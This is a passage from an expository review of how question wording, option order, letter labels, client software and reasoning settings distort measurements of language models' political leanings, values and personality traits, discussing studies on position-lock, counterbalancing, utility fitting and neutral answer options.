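Small changes in wording can also move a model's political coordinates. Röttger and colleagues rephrased the question before each multiple-choice statement in ten ways, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". The two most distant results were (−1.5, −1.9) and (−3.2, −4.4) for GPT-3.5, and (−3.6, −5.2) and (−6.0, −3.5) for Mistral 7B. The results in each pair are about 3 points apart, farther than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's own chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory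 answers to 23 of the statements and Mistral 7B to 14.

Both models nevertheless stayed on the libertarian left throughout. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends continued use of the test partly on similar grounds, citing Rozado's (2024) finding that the direction of models' political bias is consistent across questionnaires. This consistency supports claims about a model's general political direction but not about small differences between models or languages.

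In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, with each statement in a separate conversation and four repetitions. With the official questionnaires, GPT-3.5 scored 2.13 points further to the economic right in Spanish than in English. This difference was about twice as large as its variation between repetitions.

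The researchers then paraphrased all three questionnaires by machine-translating them into German and back. GPT-3.5's shift between English and Spanish disappeared, while three other models showed new shifts. Positive numbers in the table mean the model scored further to the right in Spanish.

| Model | Official wording | Paraphrased wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.13 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | −0.06 | −1.91 |
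| GPT-5.2 | −0.09 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.00 | −1.47 |
| Mistral Large | −1.72 | −1.56 |

Much of this may come from the English version. Paraphrasing it moved four of the five models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis, which would make an unchanged Spanish score look more left-wing by comparison. A researcher who used only the official questionnaires might conclude that GPT-3.5 is more right-wing in Spanish, while one who used only the paraphrases might conclude that GPT-4o is more left-wing in Spanish. Both would be treating a difference that depends on the wording as a property of the model.

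Some differences between languages remained after paraphrasing. GPT-3.5 scored 4.78 points further to the right in French than in English with the official wording, and 2.59 points further with the paraphrases. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, scored further to the left in French with both wordings. Automatic translation into German and back may have changed the meaning of some statements, so part of the effect of paraphrasing could be a reasonable response to different content.

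### Has training instilled a value?

Format can also affect conclusions about how a model acquired its values. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on answers to opinion questions. They chose questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer. They then counted how many of a model's answers matched each group's majority answer, *n*₁ and *n*₂, and calculated

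agreement with group 1 = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

A score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often. On questions covered by the training, the models generally amplified the imbalance in their training data. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72 for agreement with Democrats after training on data in which 60 percent of the answers were Democratic.

This result could mean that the training gave the model a political leaning, or only that it taught the model which number to give for each question, since the options were numbered and the model had learned to answer with a number. Suppose most Democrats answer a question with "1. A great deal" and most Republicans with "4. Not at all". A model trained on the Democratic answer could learn to favour "a great deal" or just to answer this question with 1. Its answers can't show which it has learned if the options stay in their original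 order.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained models with the options reversed but the numbers still running upwards from 1. In the example, a model that had learned the content would now answer 4, which has become "a great deal", while a model that had learned the number would still answer 1, which is now the Republican answer. In most cases, reversing the options reversed the measured effect of training, so the more a model's training data favoured one group, the less its answers agreed with that group. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned preferences for option labels.

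The opinion training also changed which numbers the models chose on WinoGrande, a task unrelated to opinions. Each question has two numbered options for completing a sentence, and "1" is correct about half the time. After the training, the share of questions that a model answered with "1" ranged from 13 to 95 percent. In the data on religion, one group's majority answer had the higher number on 67 percent of the questions covered by the training, and models trained to favour that group chose "1" on WinoGrande less often than models trained to favour the other group.

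Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the exaggeration of imbalances as robust to the prompt template. It was robust to their two changes to the instructions, which altered the range of agreement scores by no more than 0.15. Replacing the numbers with letters preserved most of the effect in models trained only to imitate example answers, but weakened it considerably in models that were then trained with rewards for preferred answers. Changing the labels is a weak test because the first option stays first whether it is labelled "1" or "A". Only reversing the options separates their content from their position, and this usually changed the direction of the effect.

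Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models on the opinion-trained models' answers to other tasks, including mathematics problems without answer options. The smaller models then leaned slightly towards the same groups as the models that had produced the answers. The researchers argue that a preference for certain numbers can't be the whole explanation, since this happened even with tasks that had no numbered options. But they measured the smaller models' leanings with numbered opinion questions, so such a preference could still look like a shared value if it had somehow passed from one model to the other.

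Answers from some models without this special training also depended on option order. Liu and colleagues gave the same five prompt templates to three ordinary models trained to follow instructions. On average, answers under the reversed template differed from those under another template on 47 to 51 percent of questions, compared with 28 to 45 percent for the other templates.

To show that training instilled a value, researchers therefore need evidence that the change in the model's answers follows the content of the options rather than their numbers. They can shuffle the options during training, so that no number consistently stands for one group's answer, and then test the model in both orders. Averaging the two orders is not enough, because a model that learned only the numbers could score about 0.5, which correctly shows no political leaning but hides how strongly training changed its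 answers.

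## Is always answering "A" a bias or a way of showing indifference?

Always answering "A" can be either, and counterbalancing turns both into the same even split. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, treat that split as an accurate record of indifference. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, argue that it can just as well come from a model whose answer doesn't depend on the options.

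### From choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's choices are consistent enough to describe with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer as a state of the world, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments, they presented each pair ten times in each order. If a model picks the parrot ten times out of ten in one order and four times out of ten in the other, its probability of preferring the parrot is 14/20, or 0.7.

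Choices like these are never perfectly consistent, so the researchers used a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next. In the version they chose, called a Thurstonian model, the utility of outcome *x* follows a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ).

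The numerator is the average difference between the two utilities. The denominator is the standard deviation of that difference, assuming the two utilities vary independently. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, which turns a number into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the denominator is 1 and the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84. If the means are equal, it is Φ(0), or 0.5. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce all the observed choices.

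The formula has no term for letters or positions, so Mazeika and colleagues have to remove any preference for "A" from the data before fitting, which they do by averaging over both orders. The formula then described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Circular preferences (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z*, *z* over *x*) were also rarer in larger models, falling below 1 percent of sampled triples in the largest. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have coherent values.

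### The argument for indifference

Order effects also became rarer as models grew, but they did not disappear. Mazeika and colleagues looked at pairs for which a model had no clear preference across the two orders. GPT-4o often favoured "A" on these pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". A forced choice does not allow a tie, so the researchers suggest that a model settles on one letter to mean "no preference".

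They offer two pieces of evidence. First, they fitted the utility model to some of a model's choices and used it to predict the rest. For many models, the predictions were clearly more accurate when the choices were averaged over both orders. Second, GPT-4o answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, in either order, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000.

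The better predictions are weak evidence of indifference, because they would appear whatever caused the fixed letter. Suppose a model ranks most outcomes consistently but answers "A" in both orders for a tenth of the pairs. If the researcher asks in only one order, each of those pairs counts as a win for the outcome listed first, and no set of utilities can predict that. Averaging over both orders turns these arbitrary wins into ties, which improves the fit whether the model was indifferent between the outcomes or didn't take them into account. A model that answered "B" to every question would produce only ties, and the formula would fit them perfectly if all 500 outcomes had the same mean.

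The car example is more informative because GPT-4o's answers changed with the stakes. The model was clearly using the content at $1,000 and $10,000, and a person might well hesitate somewhere in between. Inconsistency around such points is normal in people too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which people's circular choices were concentrated among options of nearly equal value.

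Still, GPT-4o may not be using "A" as a placeholder in this example. An ordinary token bias, the pull towards a letter described earlier, would have the same effect, since it decides the answer whenever it is stronger than the model's preference between the options. Whether the letter is a placeholder or a tie-breaker makes little difference for measurement, because under both accounts, answering with the same letter every time means that the two options are close in value. However, a model might also do this when the options are not close in value.

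### How averaging can hide a position-lock

Won, Jang and Kim compared nine models on 18 dilemmas that no rule settles, such as fairness versus the greatest total benefit, or candour versus care. They asked the questions in Korean and required single-letter answers. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, with the option labels swapped in half of the trials. *P* is the share of the 40 answers that chose a designated side of the dilemma, whatever its letter.

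To summarize how firmly a model takes sides, the researchers calculated an extremity index:

extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2|*P* − 0.5|.

A model scores 1 on that dilemma if it always takes the same side and 0 if it splits its answers evenly. A researcher would normally take a low average to mean that the model is neutral or undecided about values.

On the fairness dilemma, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the labels changed and chose the same side in 93 percent of its answers, for a score of 0.86. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order. It therefore chose each side 20 times, so *P* is 0.5 and the score is 0. A model that weighed both sides and found them equal would get the same score. Won and colleagues compare Opus to a student who marks the first option without reading the question. An examiner who reverses the options on half of the papers will record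 that student as perfectly balanced.

The difference is visible in the raw letters but not in the index. Won and colleagues' position-lock fraction is the share of dilemmas for which a model's more common letter was the same in both orders. The table's middle column is the highest extremity a model could reach if its locked dilemmas contributed nothing and it was completely consistent on the rest.

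| Model | Dilemmas with the same letter in both orders | Ceiling on extremity | Measured extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18 of 18 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 18 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 of 18 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 of 18 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Grok 3 | 2 of 18 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 18 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
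| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 18 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 18 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The position-lock fraction and the extremity index have a correlation of −0.986, but most of this follows from the definitions, as Won and colleagues point out. A locked dilemma has a *P* near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index, so every additional lock lowers the index's maximum possible value by 1/18. Any set of models that is fairly consistent on its unlocked dilemmas would produce a correlation close to −1. The maximum is only approximate because a dilemma counts as locked when the majority letter stays the same, even if the minority of answers follows the content. DeepSeek scores slightly above zero on the index because it chose "B" in only 95 percent of its answers.

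Extremity is more useful when measured only on the dilemmas where the model's letter changed when the labels did. It was 0.62 for Opus, across seven such dilemmas, and 0.87 for Sonnet, across nine. Both models therefore took sides when they used the content, so it would be wrong to describe either as neutral about values in general.

### How many locks would chance produce?

A model could also repeat a letter by luck. Imagine one that is indifferent about every dilemma and picks its letters by tossing a coin. In 20 tosses, "A" has a majority with probability 0.412, "B" with the same probability, and the rest are ties. The chance that the same letter wins in both orders is

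2 × 0.412² = 0.339,

so about six of the 18 dilemmas would look locked. DeepSeek's 18 and Opus's 11 are well above this level. Sonnet's nine are not significantly above it (*p* ≈ 0.12), and Won and colleagues leave its case open.

They may be too cautious about Sonnet. The figure of six applies to a model that answers all 18 dilemmas at random, but Sonnet took clear sides on about half of them. Random answers on the other nine would make about three look locked. The letter would also switch on a few of them, which would have pulled Sonnet's extremity on its unlocked dilemmas well below 0.87. All nine kept the same letter, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

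The chance level rules out random answering, but Opus could still be indifferent. According to Mazeika and colleagues, an indifferent model gives the same letter every time instead of choosing at random. Opus's 11 locks could therefore be 11 dilemmas on which it has no preference, and finding out whether they are takes a different kind of evidence.

### The same model through a different client

Won and colleagues obtained such evidence by asking the same models the same questions through other software. The Claude results in the table came from Claude Code, a command-line program that adds its own instructions to the prompt. The researchers repeated the test through the raw API, which lets developers send prompts directly to the model, and then again with reasoning enabled.

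| Model | Measure | Original client | Raw API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Position-lock fraction | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Position-lock fraction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Position-lock fraction | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

DeepSeek has no middle reading because it returned empty answers when it had no room to reason. It originally ran in a general-purpose agent program that tightly limited its output.

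Many dilemmas that looked balanced through one client did not look balanced through another, which suggests that a fixed letter does not always mean indifference. Outside Claude Code, Sonnet's locks fell from nine to five and its extremity rose from 0.48 to 0.79, but it did not switch sides on any dilemma. Its even splits in Claude Code hid choices that it made clearly elsewhere. The client's instructions could instead have made the model indifferent, but that is hard to believe of DeepSeek, which would have had to be indifferent about all 18 dilemmas and then take sides on most of them once it could reason.

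Won and colleagues claim only that the early readings measured the choice of letter, not that the later ones are the models' true values. To test whether hidden instructions could be responsible, they added a generic set of instructions for an AI agent to the API prompt. This moved Opus's choice probabilities by 0.17 on average and Sonnet's by 0.13, so such instructions can change the answers, but it did not bring Opus's answers any closer to those from Claude Code. The cause of Opus's locks there remains unknown. The problem also occurs outside Anthropic's software. GPT-5.5 gave almost the same answers through its usual client and the API, but changed sides on three dilemmas in a third program.

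Won and colleagues measured all of these numbers in July 2026 on particular versions of the models and clients, and they advise measuring again after any update. In an appendix, they test whether the locks persist in later models. In one batch with reasoning enabled and questions in Korean, Opus 5 gave the same letter in both orders on three of the 18 dilemmas, and Opus 4.8 did so on four. They conclude that position-lock persists, but the evidence is thin, because a model that chose at random on a few balanced dilemmas could produce some of those locks. When they gave Opus 5 the questions in English, it locked on at most one dilemma, even at settings where it never reasoned.

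### Does reasoning make answers more or less stable?

The position-lock fractions fall in every row of the table as access to reasoning increases. Yet Tosato and colleagues shuffled and paraphrased personality items in their PERSIST framework and found that reasoning usually made answers more variable. These results are compatible because the lock fraction measures whether a model changes its letter to follow the content when the labels swap, while PERSIST measures how much the model's ratings vary.

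A fully locked model always gives the same letter within one order. Suppose a model answers "B" 20 times out of 20 in both orders, then begins to reason and chooses the fair option 15 times out of 20 in each order. It is no longer locked, because its most frequent letter now changes when the options swap labels. But its answers within each order, which used to be unanimous, now split 15 to 5, so the model has become more consistent across orders and less consistent within each one.

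Sonnet's results hint at this pattern. With reasoning enabled, it followed the letters less (its lock fraction fell from 0.28 to 0.17), but it was also less uniform in the side it took (its extremity fell from 0.79 to 0.67).

Reasoning probably did less to remove the locks than the table suggests. Most of the rise in extremity came with the move from Claude Code to the API, and reasoning was off both before and after that move. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 reasoned in only 127 of 720 answers, and on half of the dilemmas it never did. Its locks fell from seven to four, though the exact figures depend on how one counts ties. Sonnet reasoned in 83 percent of its answers, but its locks fell only from five to three, and it had four in another batch with a lower output limit. DeepSeek improved the most, but its client and reasoning setting changed at the same time.

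An experiment that varied only Opus 5's effort setting found no effect on locks. The share of answers with reasoning rose from zero to 22 percent, while locks stayed at zero or one. This is only weak evidence that reasoning doesn't reduce locks, because there were hardly any to remove.

### Disagreements between models that survive

Position-lock also distorts comparisons between models. Researchers often measure the distance between two models as the average difference between their values of *P*. If one model has a *P* of 0.95 on a dilemma and a locked model has 0.5, the difference is 0.45, even though the locked model has not taken the other side. DeepSeek's average distance from each of the other eight models ranged from 0.16 to 0.47, and none of it came from dilemmas on which DeepSeek and the other model favoured opposite sides.

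Won and colleagues therefore counted a dilemma as a real disagreement only when the two models fell on opposite sides of 0.5, each by more than 0.1. A fully locked model can't meet this condition. GPT-5.5 and Grok 3 still disagreed on ten of the 18 dilemmas, Fable 5 and Gemini on nine, and Haiku and Grok on eight. Across Grok's comparisons with five other models, opposite choices made up 73 to 88 percent of the total distance, or 62 to 88 percent with the required margin raised to 0.16. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 18 dilemmas, and the interval for Grok and Fable 5 runs from 38 to 92 percent.

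Most disagreements between Claude models did not hold up. Opus and Sonnet appeared to take opposite sides on seven dilemmas, but only two met the stricter condition. Haiku, the smaller model, still took sides more firmly than Opus in all three setups, which were the original client, the API and a run with reasoning enabled. Haiku needed a different reasoning mode from Opus, so the settings in the reasoning comparison weren't identical.

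### Giving the model a neutral option

If a fixed letter stands in for "no preference", an obvious check is to let the model say so. Khan and colleagues did this for the best-known result in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Mazeika and colleagues had fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

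and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Even a slight difference between countries can produce an exchange rate of ten to one when utility rises slowly with the number of lives. If *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the difference in *b* divided by *a*, and *a* is small when utility rises slowly. An exchange rate is also a point of indifference, so it depends on reading even splits correctly. However, the curves use many comparisons, so a few locks would not determine the result.

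Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison. On a four-point scale without a middle, it ranked some countries above others. They conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the question. They report average ratings rather than exchange rates, so the experiment reproduces the general finding but not the ten-to-one ratio.

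GPT-4o could not have produced this ranking by always giving the same answer. Khan and colleagues compared every pair in both orders and converted the ratings back, so a fixed answer would have cancelled out and left every country with the same score. The country names must have affected GPT-4o's answers when it could not declare a tie.

"No preference" is plausibly the more authentic answer, since it was available alongside the alternatives and GPT-4o chose it every time. A forced choice can turn a very slight leaning into a consistent ranking, much as someone with no preference between two identical cups might always take the nearer one. But training could also have taught the model that it should say human lives have equal value. Mazeika and colleagues expect this, and argue that a model may deny a bias when asked outright and still show it across many choices.

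The neutral answer better predicts what GPT-4o will say when a user asks whose lives matter more. The forced answers may be more useful for predicting its behaviour if someone uses it to rank applications for emergency aid and allows no ties. Neither result supports the claim that GPT-4o values people of one nationality ten times as much as people of another.

Another experiment could test the neutral answer by varying the number of lives. A model that values all lives equally should answer "No preference" when the choice is between one life and another, but not when it is between one life and a thousand. If it answered "No preference" both times, it would be repeating a stock phrase instead of comparing the outcomes.

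Opus 4.8 sometimes gave a neutral response when the prompt hadn't asked for one. Through the API, it declined to pick a letter in 74 of 720 answers, often because a single letter would distort a judgment that depends on the situation. Through Claude Code it never declined, and in a separate run the generic agent instructions reduced its refusals from 85 to zero. A dataset may therefore contain no refusals because of the client's instructions.

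Careless scoring can make refusals look like locks. On a dilemma about pleasure and discipline, Haiku refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 answers. Won and colleagues' original program counted any "A" or "B" in the text as a choice, even in sentences explaining why Haiku would not choose. This made the dilemma look locked, but it no longer did once they counted only answers that began with "A" or "B".

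### Varying the stakes

The car example suggests a general test, which is to choose a question where the model always gives the same letter and improve one of the options step by step. If the model was indifferent because the options were close in value, its choice should start to depend on their content as the gap widens. If it still gives the same letter when one option is far better, it isn't using the content, and calling it indifferent would be a mistake.

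A simple model of the choice shows what to expect. Suppose a model favours "A" so strongly that it picks it 95 percent of the time when nothing else separates the options, which corresponds to log-odds of about 3. The content adds its own log-odds in favour of outcome *x*:

| Log-odds from content | Picks *x* when *x* is A | Picks *x* when *x* is B | Average of both orders | Without the letter bias |
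|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

In the first two rows, the model mostly answers "A" in both orders, but it is indifferent only in the first. In the second, it would choose *x* 73 percent of the time if the letters had no effect, but averaging across the two orders reduces this to 55 percent. With 40 answers, a researcher could not distinguish 55 percent from an even split. Averaging choices keeps the bias from favoring either option, but it also makes real preferences look weaker.

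Buchanan and Foster avoid this in their study of investment choices by averaging log-odds instead of choices. They take the log-odds of answering "A" in each order and halve the difference. In the second row this gives ½[(3 + 1) − (3 − 1)] = 1, the preference due to the content alone. The calculation assumes that the letter adds the same amount in both orders. It also requires the model's probabilities. If a researcher sees only that the model answered "B" 20 times out of 20 in each order, the log-odds could be almost anything, so the preference can't be calculated.

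Their data, described earlier, also cover both ends of the range of stakes. Most models locked onto one letter when the portfolios were identical, but every model favoured a clearly better portfolio after the correction. Because of the correction, these data don't show how often the letter itself changed, but they do show that the content had the right effect on models that had looked completely locked. Buchanan and Foster report that position affected choices only when the options were nearly equal in value. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' reading for prompts like these, which asked for an immediate answer without reasoning.

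DeepSeek's 18 locks fit the other reading better, since the dilemmas stayed the same and only the access to the model changed. The question is still open for Opus because Won and colleagues did not vary the stakes. We don't know whether it would have kept answering "B" on the fairness dilemma if the unfair option had helped a hundred times as many people.

Money is a convenient way to vary the stakes, but a model's own price estimates don't reliably show where indifference lies. Ford and colleagues described a person's preferences to six models and asked for the most that person would pay for each of several flights, apartments or hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between two offers. If someone would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200, a $50 discount on the second should make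 them indifferent. The models' answers to the two kinds of question differed by large amounts, and continued to differ when the questions were repeated. The price a model names as the point of indifference may therefore not be the price at which its choices change. It is safer to find that point by changing the sums in the forced choice itself, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the car.

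## Which findings about traits and values hold up when the format changes?

Strong preferences, broad differences between models and people, and rankings of widely differing models often hold up when the format changes. Exact scores are much less dependable. Some of the most stable results describe how a model answers questions rather than a trait or value.

### Consistent answers across 1,250 prompts

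The most detailed defence of personality tests for language models is the study described earlier, in which Serapio-García and colleagues used 1,250 versions of each item. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 scales for related qualities such as aggression and creativity. A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025.

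They began with reliability, which here means that the answers to a scale's items fit together. The best-known measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items, it is

α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score).

If the items vary independently, the variance of the total equals the sum of the items' variances, and α is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies much more, and α approaches 1. Serapio-García and colleagues calculated α over the 1,250 prompts and required at least 0.70 on α and two similar measures.

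On the IPIP-NEO, α ranged from 0.95 to 0.98 for Flan-PaLM 540B, a Google model trained to follow instructions, and from 0.95 to 0.97 for GPT-4o. For PaLM 62B, a base model, it ranged from −0.55 to 0.67.

A preference for certain numbers can't easily explain such high values of α. The IPIP-NEO has similar numbers of positively keyed and reverse-keyed items. If the prompts differed only in how readily they made a model choose high numbers, a prompt that raised the score on "worry about things" would lower it on "remain calm under pressure" after reverse-scoring, and α would be low or negative. The answers must therefore have varied with the content of the items. But α can't detect a bias that is the same under every prompt, because adding half a point to every answer doesn't change any of the variances.

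Serapio-García and colleagues then compared the two questionnaires. A model's extraversion score on one should correlate strongly with its extraversion score on the other (convergent validity) and much less with its scores for other traits (discriminant validity). They required the average correlation for matching traits to be at least 0.60, and at least 0.40 higher than the correlations for different traits.

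| Model | Correlation for matching traits | Gap to different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Five of the 18 models met both thresholds: GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and the three larger versions of Flan-PaLM. All six base models failed. GPT-3.5's two extraversion scores agreed well, but its scores for different traits also tended to rise and fall together, so the tests barely distinguished one trait from another.

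The 1,250 prompts were less varied than they might seem. The five ways of introducing a statement were phrases such as "Considering the statement" and "Thinking about the statement", and the five requests for a rating differed by only a few words. Every request the researchers list presents the scale from lowest to highest. The study therefore shows that scores can be consistent across biographies and small changes in wording, but it didn't test whether they stay consistent when the options are reversed.

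### Can one model stand in for a population?

Psychologists normally calculate these statistics from many people's answers. Here one model played all the characters, so Gupta and colleagues compared the method to one person impersonating many.

Researchers add personas because a single model's answers vary very little without them. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, could not run their main analysis on answers collected without personas or other prompts designed to add variation, even with more random sampling. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) also describes repeated answers from one model as far more alike than those of any human sample. If the differences between respondents have to come from the personas, high reliability means that the model plays those personas consistently.

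The characters may also differ from one another in ways that real people don't. When people fill in the BFI-2, a revised Big Five Inventory, their answers sort the items into five groups that match the five traits. Sühr and colleagues collected 100 completed questionnaires from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 playing various personas, and none of the models' answers produced these groups. Serapio-García and colleagues ran a similar, exploratory analysis. More than 72 percent of the items fell into the expected group for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45 percent did for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

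Serapio-García and colleagues consider this kind of analysis unsuitable for their data, because reusing the same biographies doesn't produce the random differences found among individuals. That is a fair point, but it also makes their reliability figures harder to interpret, because the 1,250 results don't come from 1,250 independent respondents.

They also compared test scores with behaviour. They told four models to play characters with particular trait levels, such as extremely low extraversion, and had them write social media posts. A separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts. Its ratings correlated with the test scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. However, the models produced both the test answers and the posts from the same character descriptions. The correlation is good evidence that these models can follow a description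 in two different tasks, but we can learn little from it about the character of a model without one.

### Do models keep their places in a ranking?

Another approach treats each model as one respondent and checks whether the same models score high under different formats. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) did this with 17 models and statements from 15 questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes. A model's score was the share of its answers that supported the authoritarian side. In the closed version, models picked an option from a graded scale. In the open version, they wrote a reasoned answer, and three other models judged whether it agreed with the statement.

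Einwiller and colleagues then reversed the order of the response options. Across models, scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 for closed answers and 0.73 for open ones. The average score rose by 0.03 for closed answers and fell by 0.03 for open ones, and they conclude that order had no significant effect.

They were right to report the average change as well, because a correlation ignores any shift that all the models share. Consider five imaginary models scored from 1 to 5:

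| Model | Original order | Reversed order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.9 | +0.9 |
| B | 2.4 | 3.5 | +1.1 |
| C | 2.8 | 3.7 | +0.9 |
| D | 3.2 | 4.2 | +1.0 |
| E | 3.6 | 4.7 | +1.1 |

The correlation is 0.99 and the ranking stays the same, but every score rises by about a point. Models B and C move from below the midpoint of 3 to above it. A researcher can still say that C scores higher than B, but not that C scores low.

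A small average change can also hide larger changes in individual models that go in opposite directions. If the scores are equally spread out in both orders, with standard deviation *s*, the changes have a standard deviation of

*s* × √(2(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the correlation. This is 0.37*s* for a correlation of 0.93 and 0.73*s* for one of 0.73. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an individual model would typically move by about 4 points relative to the average with closed answers and 7 with open ones. Models at opposite ends of the ranking would keep their places, while neighbours could easily swap.

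Some of that movement comes from errors by the judges, which detected only 38 percent of the authoritarian answers in a sample that people had marked. These errors make the open scores noisy and would lower their correlation even if option order had no effect.

The closed scores could also look more stable than the answers they are based on. Many of the questionnaires mix authoritarian and anti-authoritarian statements, and a balanced mix can hide position-lock, as it does on a personality scale.

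### What a stable ranking measures

Even a perfectly stable ranking may not rank models by the intended trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item IPIP questionnaire and separated each model's trait from its response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says. On a five-point scale, their formulas are

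trait = 3 + ½(*F* − *R*) and bias = ½(*F* + *R*) − 3,

where *F* is the average raw answer to positively keyed items and *R* the average raw answer to reverse-keyed ones.

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on statements such as "Am the life of the party" and 3.4 on statements such as "Don't talk a lot". Its trait score is 3.4 and its bias is 0.8. If a researcher used only the positively keyed items, the model's extraversion score would be 4.2 and it would look outgoing. If they used only the reverse-keyed items, they would flip 3.4 to get 2.6, and the model would look reserved.

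Among the models, response bias accounted for 81 to 90 percent of the variation that Meyer and colleagues attributed to either trait or bias, compared with 9 to 16 percent among nearly 21,000 people. Each model's biases were stable, particularly within the same questionnaire, so a model could keep its rank just by consistently choosing high or low answers.

This might help to explain another of Einwiller and colleagues' results. They measured how often 14 of the models expressed authoritarian views in response to realistic requests, such as writing a policy statement. The closed scores, which were more stable when the options were reversed, had almost no correlation with this frequency (0.01), while the open scores had a correlation of 0.65. With so few models, both figures are very uncertain, and Einwiller and colleagues did not test whether response bias caused the difference.

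Differences between models on the Big Five may be small in any case. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models and found that differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits also had correlations of at least 0.92 with one another. Ranking models by agreeableness could therefore produce nearly the same order as ranking them by conscientiousness.

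### Exact scores and the direction of a preference

A model's exact score depends on the task as well as the format. On the open version of the authoritarianism questionnaires, the models' scores ranged from 15 to 79 percent. In response to the realistic requests, the 14 final models expressed authoritarian views less than 8 percent of the time. This may be partly because a request for a policy statement offers fewer chances to express such a view. Still, a score such as "30 percent authoritarian" means little without the name of the test.

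The direction of a preference is more likely to hold up across formats when the score is far from neutral. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B stayed on the libertarian left of the Political Compass however Röttger and colleagues phrased the question, and several disagreements between models remained after Won and colleagues checked for position-lock. By contrast, GPT-NeoX-20B's neuroticism score crossed the human average when Song and colleagues reversed the order of the options.

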